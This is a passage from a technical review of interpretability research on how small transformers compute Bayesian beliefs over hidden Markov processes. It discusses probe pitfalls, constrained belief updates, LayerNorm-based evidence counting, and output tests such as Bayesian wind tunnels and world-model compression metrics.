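This arrangement fails when the tokens are noisy. Shai and colleagues gave each token a probability ε of being replaced by a random one. A replacement randomizes all five symbols at once, so evidence that one symbol is genuine is also evidence that the others are. In a smaller example, two hidden bits are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and an observer is shown either the bits or, half the time, a random pair instead. After seeing 1 and 1, the observer should believe that each bit is 1 with probability 0.75 and that both are 1 with probability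 0.625. Multiplying the separate beliefs gives only 0.5625 for both, and the KL divergence from the correct joint posterior to this product is about 0.05 nats. Probes for the two separate beliefs could fit perfectly without revealing this error.

At every noise level, the networks first compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. The activations stayed near ten dimensions when there was little noise, and slowly expanded to more dimensions when there was more. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers are biased towards separate beliefs, even when this makes their predictions somewhat less accurate. The order of learning supports this, but we would also expect that order if separate beliefs provide most of the improvement in prediction and training makes the largest improvements first.

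### A hidden ring in ordinary-looking text

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) brought the test closer to real language. The language model Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight directions at every token. The directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many simpler features. The choice of direction depended on a hidden state, which moved around a ring of eight states. At each token the state stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the resulting text, without giving it any other information about the ring.

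Jerpelea could still calculate the exact posterior with a Bayesian filter, which requires only the transition matrix and the probability of the next token under each hidden state. Running Gemma with each of the eight directions in turn gives those probabilities. An ideal observer with this information identifies the current state correctly 76.2% of the time. A probe on the new transformer's best layer recovered the posterior with an R² of 0.49, and the probe's most probable state was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

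To test how much of this success depends on the correct dynamics, a control network was trained on text written with the same eight directions and the same chance of staying, but with a state that, when it changed, jumped to any of the other seven with equal probability. On documents from the ring, a probe on this network still reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of about 52%. That R² is about five-sixths of the original, even though the control network had learned the wrong transitions.

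This is possible because the text contains evidence about the current state. After enough tokens in one state, an observer can identify it under almost any assumption about how states follow one another. The control had also learned the correct average time between changes. The probe may also have supplied some of the missing structure. It was trained to predict the exact posteriors for the ring, so it could learn to give some probability to the neighbours of whichever state the activations indicated.

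Jerpelea attributes the remaining 0.08 of R² to knowledge of the ring. In support of this, the two networks performed equally well on the part of each document before the first change of state, where the ring gives no advantage. But the study trained only one network of each kind, and it did not score an exact filter that assumes uniform jumps, which would show how large the gap should be. In principle, the ring is quite informative because it makes each neighbour 3.5 times as likely a destination as under uniform jumps, which is about 1.25 nats of evidence. Jerpelea estimates that the text provides 0.05 to 0.1 nats per token, so a reader would need 13 to 25 tokens to gain as much from it.

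A separate test gives better evidence that the network learned the ring. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each hidden state, using only tokens before the first change, because later tokens can carry traces of the previous state. The previous state is always a neighbour, so these traces alone could make the averages form a ring. Jerpelea then searched for a plane in which the eight averages lay on a circle. Of the 2,520 orders around a circle, the true order fitted best. In the control network, and in another trained on text without steering, the true order ranked near the middle. This suggests that the network represented which states were neighbours, but the test does not show that it used this information to revise its beliefs.

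### Fractals in untrained networks

Recurrent networks can organize their activations by recent history before any training. In *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková found that when the initial weights are small, as is common, the activations already form clusters that correspond to Markov prediction contexts, which are groups of sequences that end in the same symbols. Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén report that one can extract working predictive models from such untrained networks.

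The cause is contraction, which means that each update brings any two internal states closer together. This happens when the weights are small, and it makes the influence of old symbols fade. *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines* proves that a machine that remembers only a fixed number of recent symbols can approximate such a network as closely as desired, on sequences of any length. *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Tiňo and Hammer, 2003) shows that the activations form fractal clusters, and that the entropy of the input limits their fractal dimension. *Analyzing Echo-state Networks Using Fractal Dimension* (Mayer and Obst, 2022) likewise attributes the fractal patterns in recurrent networks to recursion itself.

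A rule with no knowledge of probabilities illustrates the problem. Start at the centre of a triangle, and after each symbol x move halfway towards that symbol's corner v(x):

z(new) = ½z + ½v(x)

The points z form a fractal called the Sierpinski triangle. The update for z uses no transition or emission probabilities and does not apply Bayes' rule. Yet when the symbols come from Mess3, a linear probe on z explains about 97% of the variance in the exact belief. The step of one half happens to suit Mess3 very well, but in a network with many units that forget at different rates, fitting the probe could find the best combination of units.

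The halfway rule has a mean squared error of about 0.005 for each state's probability, more than ten times the error that Shai and colleagues measured for their transformer. The transformer's activations therefore encoded a more accurate belief than this simple average, but neither a fractal picture nor a high R² would be enough to distinguish the two.

Shai and colleagues partly answered this objection in 2024 by showing that the fractal emerged during training. According to *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026), which extends their experiment to a range of model sizes, they used selected checkpoints from the middle of training for the comparison. A network with random weights would have been a more direct baseline. The later study of factored beliefs used random networks to check the number of dimensions and the overlap between beliefs.

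*Markovian Circuit Tracing* trained small transformers on four-state HMMs with six symbols, varying how much each symbol revealed about the state. It then compared probes of the same kind fitted to the trained networks, to untrained copies and to a plain list of the last four symbols. The table gives the R² for trained networks and the KL between the exact beliefs and the probe's estimates (lower KL is better).

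| Information in the symbols | R², trained | KL, trained | KL, untrained | KL, last four symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.925 | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Medium | 0.849 | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Low | 0.777 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

Training gave no reliable advantage, and the list of symbols did at least as well as the trained networks in every case. An R² of 0.925 may therefore reflect only access to recent symbols.

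But these networks were trained on only 1,200 sequences, and training stopped once their loss came within 0.02 nats of the best possible. In the low-information case, even an observer who knew the hidden state exactly would improve on a fixed forecast by only about 0.019 nats, so a network that ignored its input could have met the stopping rule. The result is a strong reason for caution about the probe, but it doesn't show that a probe would find nothing more after thorough training.

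The same study did find an effect of training with a different measure. It sorted the activations into four clusters, matched the clusters to the hidden states, and counted how often the network moved from one cluster to another. In the medium case, the mean KL divergence from the true transition probabilities to those estimated from the counts was 0.221 nats for trained networks and 0.271 for untrained ones, and it was lower after training for all five random seeds. In the high-information case, the difference was too small to be reliable, and in the low-information case, neither kind of network did better than random labels.

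### What the regression contributes

The regression method also affects how exact the recovered belief appears. Emneby and colleagues derive the weight that a probe gives to each principal direction of the activations, the uncorrelated directions along which they vary:

weight = covariance with the belief / (variance + λ/n)

Here n is the number of samples, and λ sets the penalty on large weights and is zero in ordinary regression. Without the penalty, a direction that barely varies can get a very large weight. Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.1 with the belief, while a second has a variance of 0.000001 and a covariance of 0.0001. Ordinary regression gives them weights of 0.1 and 100, and they contribute equally to the variance explained. If λ/n is 0.01, the weights become about 0.099 and 0.01, and the second direction contributes almost nothing to the variance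 explained.

Emneby and colleagues found an extreme case of this in the original Mess3 transformer from 2024. A single direction, with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, held 91.5% of the ordinary probe's squared weight. The probe still predicted beliefs on new sequences with a mean squared error of only 0.0004, so testing on them did not expose the problem. The researchers then chose a penalty based on how well changes along the probe's directions controlled the network's output. With this penalty, the error on the full set of sequences rose from about 0.0001 to 0.004, and the recovered triangle was visibly distorted. The near-perfect fractal therefore depends partly on tiny variations in the activations that barely affect the forecasts.

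### From belief values to an update rule

Even a perfect probe would not show how the network computed the belief. Correct posteriors always follow the Bayesian filter from one position to the next, so the recovered values would do so whether the network updated its earlier belief or computed a new one from scratch at each position.

The control in the ring experiment shows a similar problem when the fit is imperfect. The control was trained on text with the wrong transitions, yet its activations allowed a fairly good reconstruction of the correct posterior. The R² of 0.41 is computed over all tokens, including many where the evidence already points clearly to one state. The update rule matters most just after a change, when the old belief and the new evidence disagree, and only a minority of tokens are in such positions.

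Shai and colleagues write that the belief geometry is "quite suggestive" of some form of Bayesian updating, but that they did not test this directly and do not know whether the networks contain a circuit for it. Finding such a circuit requires following the calculation through the attention layers rather than reading its result.

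## How small transformers compute beliefs without applying Bayes' rule step by step

The Bayesian filter must compute the belief after one symbol before it can process the next. A transformer works on all positions at once, and each layer can read only what lower layers have computed at earlier positions. Later positions therefore cannot use a belief in the last layer's output, where Shai and colleagues found the Mess3 fractal, as the starting point for the next update. A network with four layers can chain at most four attention steps, too few to apply ten updates one after another.

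An exact calculation does not have to process one symbol at a time. The posterior depends on a product of matrices, one per symbol. Multiplying neighbouring matrices in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs, handles ten symbols in four rounds. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combines earlier results to show that a transformer can carry out a related belief-updating method if its depth grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. One-layer transformers have only one round of attention, but they still learn to predict Mess3 well.

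### A separate correction for each symbol

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how small transformers compute beliefs without applying Bayes' rule step by step. They trained one-layer transformers with a 64-dimensional residual stream on many versions of Mess3. The versions differ in α, the probability that a state emits its own symbol, and x, the probability of moving to each of the other two states. After training, they ran every sequence of up to ten symbols through each network and examined its attention weights and activations.

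In a one-layer network, the value vector that attention fetches from an earlier position can depend only on that position and the symbol there. Simplex describes the result as what an observer should believe if the only permitted operation is adding up contributions from individual positions.

Piotrowski and colleagues answer it with a constrained update. It starts from the stationary belief π, the belief of an observer who has seen nothing, and adds a separate correction for each symbol. For Mess3, it takes the form

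r = π + Σₙ (1 − 3x)ⁿ (b(zₙ) − π)

where zₙ is the symbol n steps back and b(zₙ) is the exact belief of an observer who has seen only that symbol. The factor 1 − 3x comes from the mixing step, which shrinks any departure from the uniform belief by this amount each time. At x = 0.15 it is 0.55, so a symbol three steps back counts for about a sixth as much as the latest one.

The formula predicts what the network's parts should look like, and the trained networks largely agreed:

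- The attention weights depended mainly on distance and fell by a factor of about 1 − 3x per step, almost regardless of which symbols appeared.
- The value vectors formed three clusters, one per symbol, pointing towards the corners of the belief triangle.
- The vectors that represent the symbols at the network's input lay parallel to the value vectors. At the first two positions they pointed in the opposite direction from the predicted one, which Piotrowski and colleagues cannot explain.

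The second position also gave the first an unusually large attention weight, which the requirement that attention weights sum to one can explain. If every position after the first gives its own symbol the same weight, then at x = 0.15 the first symbol must receive 1/0.45, or about 2.2, times the weight that other symbols receive from the position just after them. To compensate, the first symbol's value vector must be shorter by the same factor, and it was shorter in the network.

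### The additive result and the exact posterior

Take x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, and suppose that states 1, 2 and 3 favour the symbols A, B and C. An observer who sees only an A believes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), so the correction for an A is (0.267, −0.133, −0.133). For the sequence A, A, B, the constrained update adds four terms:

- the stationary belief: (0.333, 0.333, 0.333)
- the B just seen: (−0.133, 0.267, −0.133)
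- the A one step back, times 0.55: (0.147, −0.073, −0.073)
- the A two steps back, times 0.3025: (0.081, −0.040, −0.040)

The additive total is (0.427, 0.486, 0.086). The exact filter instead mixes and reweights three times, which gives (0.383, 0.463, 0.154). The table lists more cases, with the KL divergence from the exact posterior to the additive result.

| Symbols | Exact belief in states 1, 2, 3 | Additive result | KL (nats) |
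|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 | 0 |
| A A | 0.735, 0.133, 0.133 | 0.747, 0.127, 0.127 | 0.0004 |
| A A B | 0.383, 0.463, 0.154 | 0.427, 0.486, 0.086 | 0.025 |
| long run of As | 0.818, 0.091, 0.091 | 0.926, 0.037, 0.037 | 0.062 |
| long run of As, then B | 0.429, 0.429, 0.143 | 0.526, 0.437, 0.037 | 0.097 |

The errors arise because the constrained update adds where Bayes' rule multiplies. In the constrained update, each A or B lowers the probability of state 3 by a fixed amount, however little is left, whereas the exact filter removes a fraction of what remains. After a long run of As and one B, the exact filter gives states 1 and 2 roughly equal probability, but the constrained update still gives more to state 1.

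With more reliable symbols or rarer switches, the sum can fall outside the triangle. It stays inside for every sequence only if α is at most 1/3 + 2x, which is 0.63 in this example. In the 2024 experiments, which used Mess3 with α = 0.85 and x = 0.05, the sum would give state 1 an impossible probability of 1.29 after two As. Piotrowski and colleagues report that the formula matches the networks closely for α between 0.2 and 0.6, and gradually less closely outside that range.

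The numbers in the table follow the longer version of the formula, in the paper's appendix. The main text also gives a shorter version that is not quite equivalent. After a single A, the shorter version gives about (0.52, 0.24, 0.24) instead of the exact (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Its corrections point in the same directions but are 29% smaller, so the predictions about directions and decay still hold.

An observer could also compute the additive result one symbol at a time, applying the mixing step to the old result and then adding the correction for the new symbol. The constrained update is therefore a leaky accumulator that works on probabilities. It has the same form as the rule of moving halfway to a corner of the triangle, with 0.55 in place of one half, which helps explain why its results also form a fractal.

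### From the additive result to the final belief

Piotrowski and colleagues found two different fractals in each network. The one just after attention resembled the constrained update, and the one in the final activations resembled the exact beliefs. The feedforward layer between them is a small network that transforms each position's vector without access to the others. It stretches some regions of the first fractal and compresses others. After a long run of As, for example, it has to turn a vector that represents 0.926 into one that represents 0.818.

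The evidence for this match is mostly visual. Piotrowski and colleagues plotted the activations along their main directions of variation and compared the plots with the shapes the theory predicts. They did not fit a probe to the known beliefs, which avoids the risk that the fitting itself produces the match, but the plots don't measure the error for individual beliefs. Simplex acknowledges that the theory works well but "not perfectly" for the activations after attention.

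The two-dimensional triangle leaves out some of the variance in the activations. At x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the two largest directions explained 89% of the variance after attention and 77% in the final activations. Adding a third direction raised both figures to at least 98%. At α = 0.2, two directions were enough to explain 98% of the final variance.

Extra directions may be necessary for an exact result, because the additive vector does not always determine the posterior. The sequences BBBBBAAAAB and ABABBABBBA give additive vectors that agree to within 0.0004 in every entry, at about (0.482, 0.480, 0.038). Their exact posteriors are (0.416, 0.440, 0.144) and (0.443, 0.413, 0.145), so the most probable state differs. A feedforward layer that received only the additive vector would need an extremely steep function to separate the two sequences, but an output halfway between their posteriors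 would be wrong by less than 0.015 for each state.

### More heads and more layers

When x is above 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative. At x = 0.5 the process never stays in the same state, so an A one step back is evidence against state 1 now, and an A two steps back is evidence for it. The corrections must alternate in sign, but attention weights cannot be negative, so Piotrowski and colleagues predicted that one attention head would not be enough.

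Networks with one head learned a distorted geometry and predicted worse in this range. In networks with two heads, the heads' value vectors pointed in opposite directions, so one head added evidence and the other subtracted it. Together they produced the alternating pattern, and the final geometry closely matched the exact one. A single layer with two heads had a low KL divergence from the optimal next-symbol forecasts at every setting tested. This is good evidence for the theory, which predicted both that one head would fail and that adding a second would fix the problem.

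The account is less precise for larger networks. When the first layer has many heads, the formula no longer matches individual heads in detail. Piotrowski and colleagues report that in networks with several layers, the later layers refine the first layer's constrained beliefs.

### Random-Random-XOR

The additive account fails completely for the process that emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or. Suppose an observer who joins at an unknown point sees a single 0. This rules out the hidden state "the first bit of the block was 1" and doubles the probability of "the first bit was 0", from 1/6 to 1/3. One step later, this information is useless on its own, because whatever the first bit was, the third is equally likely to be 0 or 1 until the observer sees the second.

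The separate correction for every earlier bit is therefore zero, so under the constrained update, attention to earlier positions should contribute nothing. But two bits together can determine the next one, so a network that followed this update would predict poorly.

Researchers at a short hackathon in 2025 trained a transformer with four layers and four heads per layer on this process to see what it does instead. They recovered the geometry of the 36 possible beliefs by fitting a regression to all the layers together, as Shai and colleagues had done. In the last layer, the weight that most heads gave to a bit decayed roughly exponentially with its distance, and the value vectors formed two loose clusters, one for each bit value. These patterns are signs of constrained updating in Mess3, but the theory doesn't predict them for this process, and the researchers could not relate the rate of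 decay to any of the process's properties.

The results are preliminary. The lowest possible loss was 89% of the loss the network reached, but a network that always forecast 50/50 would score at least 67% on this measure. The experiment also did not find the step that combines bits. An early attention layer could copy the previous bit to the current position, where a feedforward layer could compute the exclusive-or, but nobody has shown that the network does this. The main lesson is that decaying attention weights alone are weak evidence that a network is performing a constrained belief update.

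### Evidence about a common cause

In Mess3, the feedforward layer corrects the sum after attention. *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) reports a different correction in a simpler task, where the hidden quantity stays constant.

The data consist of groups of three tokens. One token gives the value of a "parent", which is plus or minus with equal probability. The other two give the values of its "children", each of which matches the parent with probability p. The three tokens appear in random order, so the network sometimes has to predict the parent from one or both children. The data include three such families, called contexts, with p = 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and each has its own six tokens.

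The correct calculation is a sum of log-odds. Each plus child adds λ = log(p/(1 − p)) to the log-odds that the parent is plus, and each minus child subtracts λ. With p = 0.8, one plus child gives the parent a probability of 0.80 of being plus, and two give 0.94. If the two children disagree, the probability returns to 0.50.

Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 transformers, each with two layers and 4,051 parameters. In one context per network, they removed the parent token from training whenever it came after both children. The network therefore had no direct training in combining two children in that context and had to apply the method it learned in the other two contexts. On these held-out cases, the KL divergence from the exact answer was about ten times the overall average, though far below that of a random baseline.

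In each network only one attention layer mattered, and it roughly averaged the vectors for the two tokens instead of adding them. Each token contributed 54% to 57% of what it contributed alone, where a sum would give 100% and an average 50%. Two plus children therefore moved the vector about as far along the direction that encodes the parent's value as one plus child did. This belief coordinate took only three values, for plus, minus and undecided, although the correct log-odds take five: 2λ, λ, 0, −λ and −2λ.

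The missing count came from the final LayerNorm, a standard operation that rescales a vector to a fixed overall size. The mechanism has three parts:

1. Each token's vector also encodes which variable the token reports. The vectors for the three variables add up to zero, so the average of any two is minus one half of the third. This part of the activation is therefore shorter after two tokens than after one.
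2. The belief coordinate stays the same when the children agree, so it makes up a larger share of the shorter vector.
3. LayerNorm brings the vector back to its fixed size and enlarges the belief coordinate in the process.

Suppose the belief part has length 1 and the variable part has length 3 after one child and 1.5 after two. Rescaling to a total length of 1 gives the belief part a length of 0.32 after one child and 0.55 after two, which is 1.75 times as large. An exact calculation requires a factor of 2, because multiplying an average by the number of items gives their sum. In the held-out contexts, the squared scale of the vector shrank only 67% as much as in the other contexts, so the networks gave too little weight to the second child.

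Mohammadpour and Franke tested whether the outputs depend on the belief coordinate by shifting it by chosen amounts just after attention. After one child, a shift equal to one child's evidence changed the parent's log-odds by slightly less than λ. After two children, the effect was larger by the factor that LayerNorm supplies.

They also checked the forecast for the other child. If b is the probability that the parent is plus, Bayes' rule requires the unseen child to be plus with probability

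p b + (1 − p)(1 − b)

With p = 0.8, raising b from 0.50 to 0.80 should raise the forecast for the child from 0.50 to 0.68. Across the range of shifts tested, the two forecasts moved together approximately as the formula requires, most accurately for p = 0.9. A probe alone could not have shown that one internal change had the right effect on both forecasts.

This test is hardest when the shift is strong, because the forecast for the child should never exceed p, however certain the parent's value becomes. A simple readout that kept the child's log-odds proportional to the parent's would be right at b = 0.80, but at b = 0.94 it would give 0.82 instead of 0.76.

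### Bayesian inference, an approximation or another algorithm

Researchers describe such networks in three ways, partly because they use "Bayesian" for different things.

Those who call the computation Bayesian can point out that Bayes' rule determines the posterior but not the order of operations used to compute it. Multiplying matrices in pairs gives the same answer as the filter, so it is no less Bayesian. On this view, Mohammadpour and Franke can justifiably call their mechanism "genuine Bayesian inference for the task", because changing the represented belief has the right effects. The held-out errors count against this description only to the extent that it requires exact numbers.

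*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) describes a transformer that learned to track hidden Markov models (HMMs) over sequences of 20 symbols and stayed close to the exact results on sequences of 30 and 50. The paper calls this strong evidence for a recursive algorithm that works the same way at every position. The results support a rule that doesn't depend on position, but they don't show that the rule is recursive. A weighted sum with decaying weights also works at any length, because old symbols barely affect it. Also, the test compares the entropy of the model's distribution with that of the exact one, and two distributions can have the same entropy while favouring different states.

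The argument for calling the computation an approximation is that its errors are systematic. In Mess3, the first stage follows a formula that differs from Bayes' rule in known ways, and later stages reduce the difference. Even very long training may not remove it entirely. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, the error of a probe for the exact Mess3 beliefs fell steadily in 16 transformers over 10 million training steps. When one of these training runs continued for 100 million steps, the error eventually rose again and then began to level off. We would expect this if the activations were approaching a representation close but not equal to the exact beliefs, and passed nearer to the exact beliefs on the way. However, this is only one run, and a simple mathematical model of this process did not fit the measurements well.

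Dai and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on a three-state hidden Markov model and found that its attention concentrated on a few recent symbols. A linear probe recovered the last eight symbols from the activations after attention, and the network's output weights nearly matched those of the best linear predictor using these eight symbols. On their account, the network is an n-gram predictor that gives each recent symbol a fixed influence and adds these influences up, so its computation can be explained without referring to beliefs.

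For the attention layer, the n-gram description is nearly the same claim as the constrained update, which is also a weighted sum over past symbols. At x = 0.15, the last eight symbols carry more than 99% of the total weight in that sum. With the belief description, the weights and the need for a second head can be derived from the HMM's transition probabilities before anyone looks at the network, whereas the n-gram weights have to be fitted. But the n-gram description assumes less, and it does not imply that the network revises a belief, when in fact the network starts afresh from the raw symbols at each position.

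"Approximate posterior, computed in parallel" is therefore the most accurate description of the Mess3 networks, while "Bayesian filter" is wrong if it refers to the steps. Several kinds of input could separate the descriptions further:

- Long runs of one symbol followed by a different one show whether later layers have fully corrected the additive result, since its errors are largest there.
- Pairs such as BBBBBAAAAB and ABABBABBBA show whether the network keeps information that the additive result loses.
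- In a process that rarely switches, a decisive symbol followed by many uninformative ones separates a filter from a short window. With a switch probability of 0.001, an exact filter is still 97% sure of the state after thirty uninformative symbols, while a predictor that sees only the last eight is back to even odds.
- In the common-cause task, a third child would show whether LayerNorm can keep counting. The correct log-odds would be three times those for one child, and nothing in the two-child result guarantees that the vector shrinks by the right amount again.

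The architecture of a one-layer transformer forces it to compute beliefs in parallel rather than sequentially. To test whether a deeper transformer computes them sequentially, a researcher could change the belief in a middle layer at one position and see whether the beliefs at later positions change as step-by-step Bayesian updating would require.

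## Output tests stricter than average error

Experiments inside a network are laborious, and researchers may be able to answer part of the question from its outputs alone. Average KL over typical sequences is the most lenient way to compare those outputs with the exact filter. For a stricter test, researchers can compare the two at every position, lengthen the sequences, check whether the model makes the same predictions after equivalent pasts, or search for the inputs on which it does worst.

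### Bayesian wind tunnels

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra make the strongest claim for output tests. They train small networks in "Bayesian wind tunnels", artificial tasks where the exact posterior can be calculated and there are far too many possible problems for a network to memorize the answers. A network that matches the exact posterior at every position must therefore compute it from the input sequence. They call such a match "strong evidence for Bayesian computation".

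In the simplest task, a hidden one-to-one mapping, one of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible, links 20 inputs to 20 outputs. The network sees one pair at a time and predicts the output for the next input. The exact prediction gives equal probability to every output not yet used, so its entropy (its uncertainty, measured in bits) falls in known steps from log₂ 20 to zero. The entropy of the transformer's predictions differed from the exact value by only 0.003 bits on average.

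Each sequence in the HMM task comes from a new process with five hidden states, five symbols, and random transition and emission probabilities. A header in the sequence encodes these probabilities. The networks trained on sequences of 20 observations, and the table gives the average error in their entropy, in bits, at that length and at longer lengths.

| Network | 20 observations | 30 observations | 50 observations |
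|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.000075 | 0.0125 | 0.0288 |
| Transformer without attention in its top two layers | 0.0016 | 0.555 | 1.79 |
| Feedforward network of the same size | 0.409 | not given | 0.402 |

The variant without late attention would pass almost any test at the training length, where its error is under 0.002 bits. At 50 observations, it does much worse than the feedforward network, which never learned to track the state. A position-by-position match can therefore come from a computation that works only for the lengths in the training data.

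Three details limit what the figures for the full transformer can support. The first is the training target. In their theoretical section, Agarwal and colleagues write that the models predict the next observation, and they define the exact entropy accordingly. But in their description of the experiment, the network learns to output the posterior over the hidden states. If that description is correct, the result shows that a transformer can compute posteriors when trained to output them, but not that training on next-symbol prediction leads it to do so. The training signal mattered for the two-block Mamba model of Wen and colleagues, which met its target on short sequences only when trained on the exact filter's probabilities.

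The accuracy figures are also inconsistent. Agarwal and colleagues compared the full distributions as well, because different distributions can have the same entropy. For HMMs, they report an average KL of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation distance of 0.018. By Pinsker's inequality, which also holds for averages, this KL allows a total variation of at most 0.0074, or 0.0148 if total variation is defined without the usual factor of one half. Either one figure is wrong or the two come from different data.

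Both figures are small, but the match seems less exact when measured by KL than by entropy. In a two-state process, moving a belief from 0.600 to 0.607 gives a KL of about 0.0001 nats and changes the entropy by 0.004 bits, more than fifty times the reported entropy error. Another transformer of almost the same size, trained for a comparison of architectures, had an entropy error of 0.049 bits, about 650 times the main transformer's error.

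Finally, the claim is narrower than the phrase "Bayesian computation" suggests. Agarwal and colleagues describe it as "a statement about the input-output function the transformer computes". In this report's terms, they claim that the outputs are right. This does not establish whether the network revises a belief from one position to the next.

### Longer sequences

The power of length as a test depends on the process, so the collapse of the variant without late attention doesn't show that length is a powerful test in general. In the wind tunnel, two random rows of the transition matrix overlap by 5/9 on average, so a single mixing step typically removes more than half of the disagreement between observers who are certain of different states. As a result, a predictor that reads only the last several symbols should do well at any length.

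Long test sequences expose errors that build up over time, especially when the hidden state rarely changes. The affine rule, for example, was far less accurate on sequences of 2,048 observations than on sequences of seven. But in the two-state example, old symbols soon have little effect on the leaky rule's predictions, so its average error is about the same after 2,000 symbols as after 20.

A model can also fail on long sequences for reasons unrelated to its beliefs. The wind-tunnel transformers learn a separate vector for each position. If training never adjusted the vectors for positions beyond the training length, those vectors could have caused the variant's collapse even if it combined evidence correctly.

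On longer sequences, a model sometimes follows a different rule rather than breaking down. *Universal priors* (2026) describes a transformer trained on artificial estimation problems that came very close to the exact Bayesian estimator under its training distribution. On longer inputs, its behaviour fitted an α-posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power α before combining it with the prior. If α is one half, for instance, 100 independent observations count as much as 50.

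### Renamed symbols and simulated futures

Exact inference doesn't depend on what the symbols are called. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) used this as a test in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*. Each sequence came from a mapping on 16 symbols that was equally likely to be a rotation (adding a fixed number modulo 16) or an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. After three input-output pairs that fit a rotation, an ideal observer gives a probability of 0.995 that the mapping is a rotation.

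In a task about rotations, a transformer's entropy error was 0.12 bits when the symbols were ordinary numbers. The error rose to 1.28 bits when every sequence renamed the symbols and gave their new order in a header, and a network more than 100 times larger also failed. Renaming did no harm in a task about mappings that undo themselves when applied twice, a property that a network can check without arithmetic. The failure with rotations therefore involved a specific calculation, not the weighing of hypotheses in general. The network's ordinary error also revealed the failure, so the experiment shows a limit on what training finds more than a fault hidden by a good score.

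A next-symbol forecast may not show how certain a model is. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every value equally likely beforehand, and 5 of 32 flips come up heads. The exact forecast for heads is 6/34, or about 0.176. A model that treated the bias as known to be 0.176 would make the same forecast.

Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, distinguish the two cases using only the model's outputs. They have the model continue the sequence many times, feeding its own samples back in, and record the share of heads in each completed sequence. If the continuations are long enough, the distribution of these shares is the posterior implied by the model's outputs. For the coin, the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.064, whereas the overconfident model's shares would cluster at 0.176. For a transformer trained on such flips, the recovered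 distribution closely matched the exact posterior, both before any flips and after 32.

Forecasts made after further evidence contain the same information. If the next ten flips were all heads, the correct forecast would rise to 16/44, or 0.364, while the overconfident model would still forecast 0.176. Simulation reveals this difference without requiring such sequences to be chosen in advance. It works for quantities that stay fixed, such as a coin's bias. In an HMM, the current state's influence fades over a long continuation, so the symbol frequencies don't reveal the initial belief about that state. Even for a coin, simulation recovers a posterior implied by the outputs, which the network may not represent at any single point in its computation.

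### Compression and distinction

One can test whether a model tracks the state by comparing its behaviour after different pasts. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) develops such tests for worlds with a finite number of states, where every token is either legal or illegal and leads to a definite next state. Two pasts lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are legal after both. Causal states are the probabilistic counterpart, grouping pasts whose continuations have the same probabilities.

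"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" uses a simple game to show why legal next moves are weak evidence that a model has learned the rules. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the board is full. A model that ignores the game and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of board positions, because a column is hardly ever full. A nearly perfect record on next moves therefore guarantees very little, even though a perfect record would guarantee that the model represents the game correctly.

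Vafa and colleagues therefore use longer continuations. A model accepts a continuation if it gives each token in it a probability above 0.01.

- Compression: take two pasts that lead to the same state, and sample 30 continuations from the model after one of them. The model passes if it accepts all of them after the other past as well.
- Distinction: take two pasts that lead to different states, and list the shortest continuations that are legal after the first but not after the second. Recall is the share of these that the model also accepts only after the first. Precision is the share of the model's own list that is correct.

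The metrics were applied to transformers trained on turn-by-turn taxi routes in Manhattan, where the state consists of the current intersection and the destination. The last column of the table shows how often a model still reached the destination when random legal turns replaced 10% of its choices.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with detours |
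|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest paths with varying traffic | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |

Without detours, all three models produced valid routes at least 96% of the time. The random-walk model's rate dropped substantially only when detours were very frequent, reaching 74% when they replaced three quarters of its turns. Its compression score depended heavily on the length of the continuation, falling from a perfect 1.00 for single turns to 0.50 for complete continuations.

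Models trained on the board game Othello showed a similar contrast. A model trained on artificial games scored 0.98 on compression, while one trained on championship games scored 0.00. When random legal moves replaced 10% of the models' choices, 97% of the first model's games remained valid, compared with 5% of the second's.

A model can have low compression and still track the state. A driver's route so far holds clues about that day's traffic, and a player's moves so far hold clues about skill. An ideal predictor would use these clues, so its forecasts would differ after two pasts that lead to the same intersection or board. Random walks contain few such clues, so the score of 0.50 is better evidence of a fault than the lower scores. The fixed threshold can also lower compression, since a legal turn with a probability of 0.011 after one past and 0.009 after the other counts as a failure.

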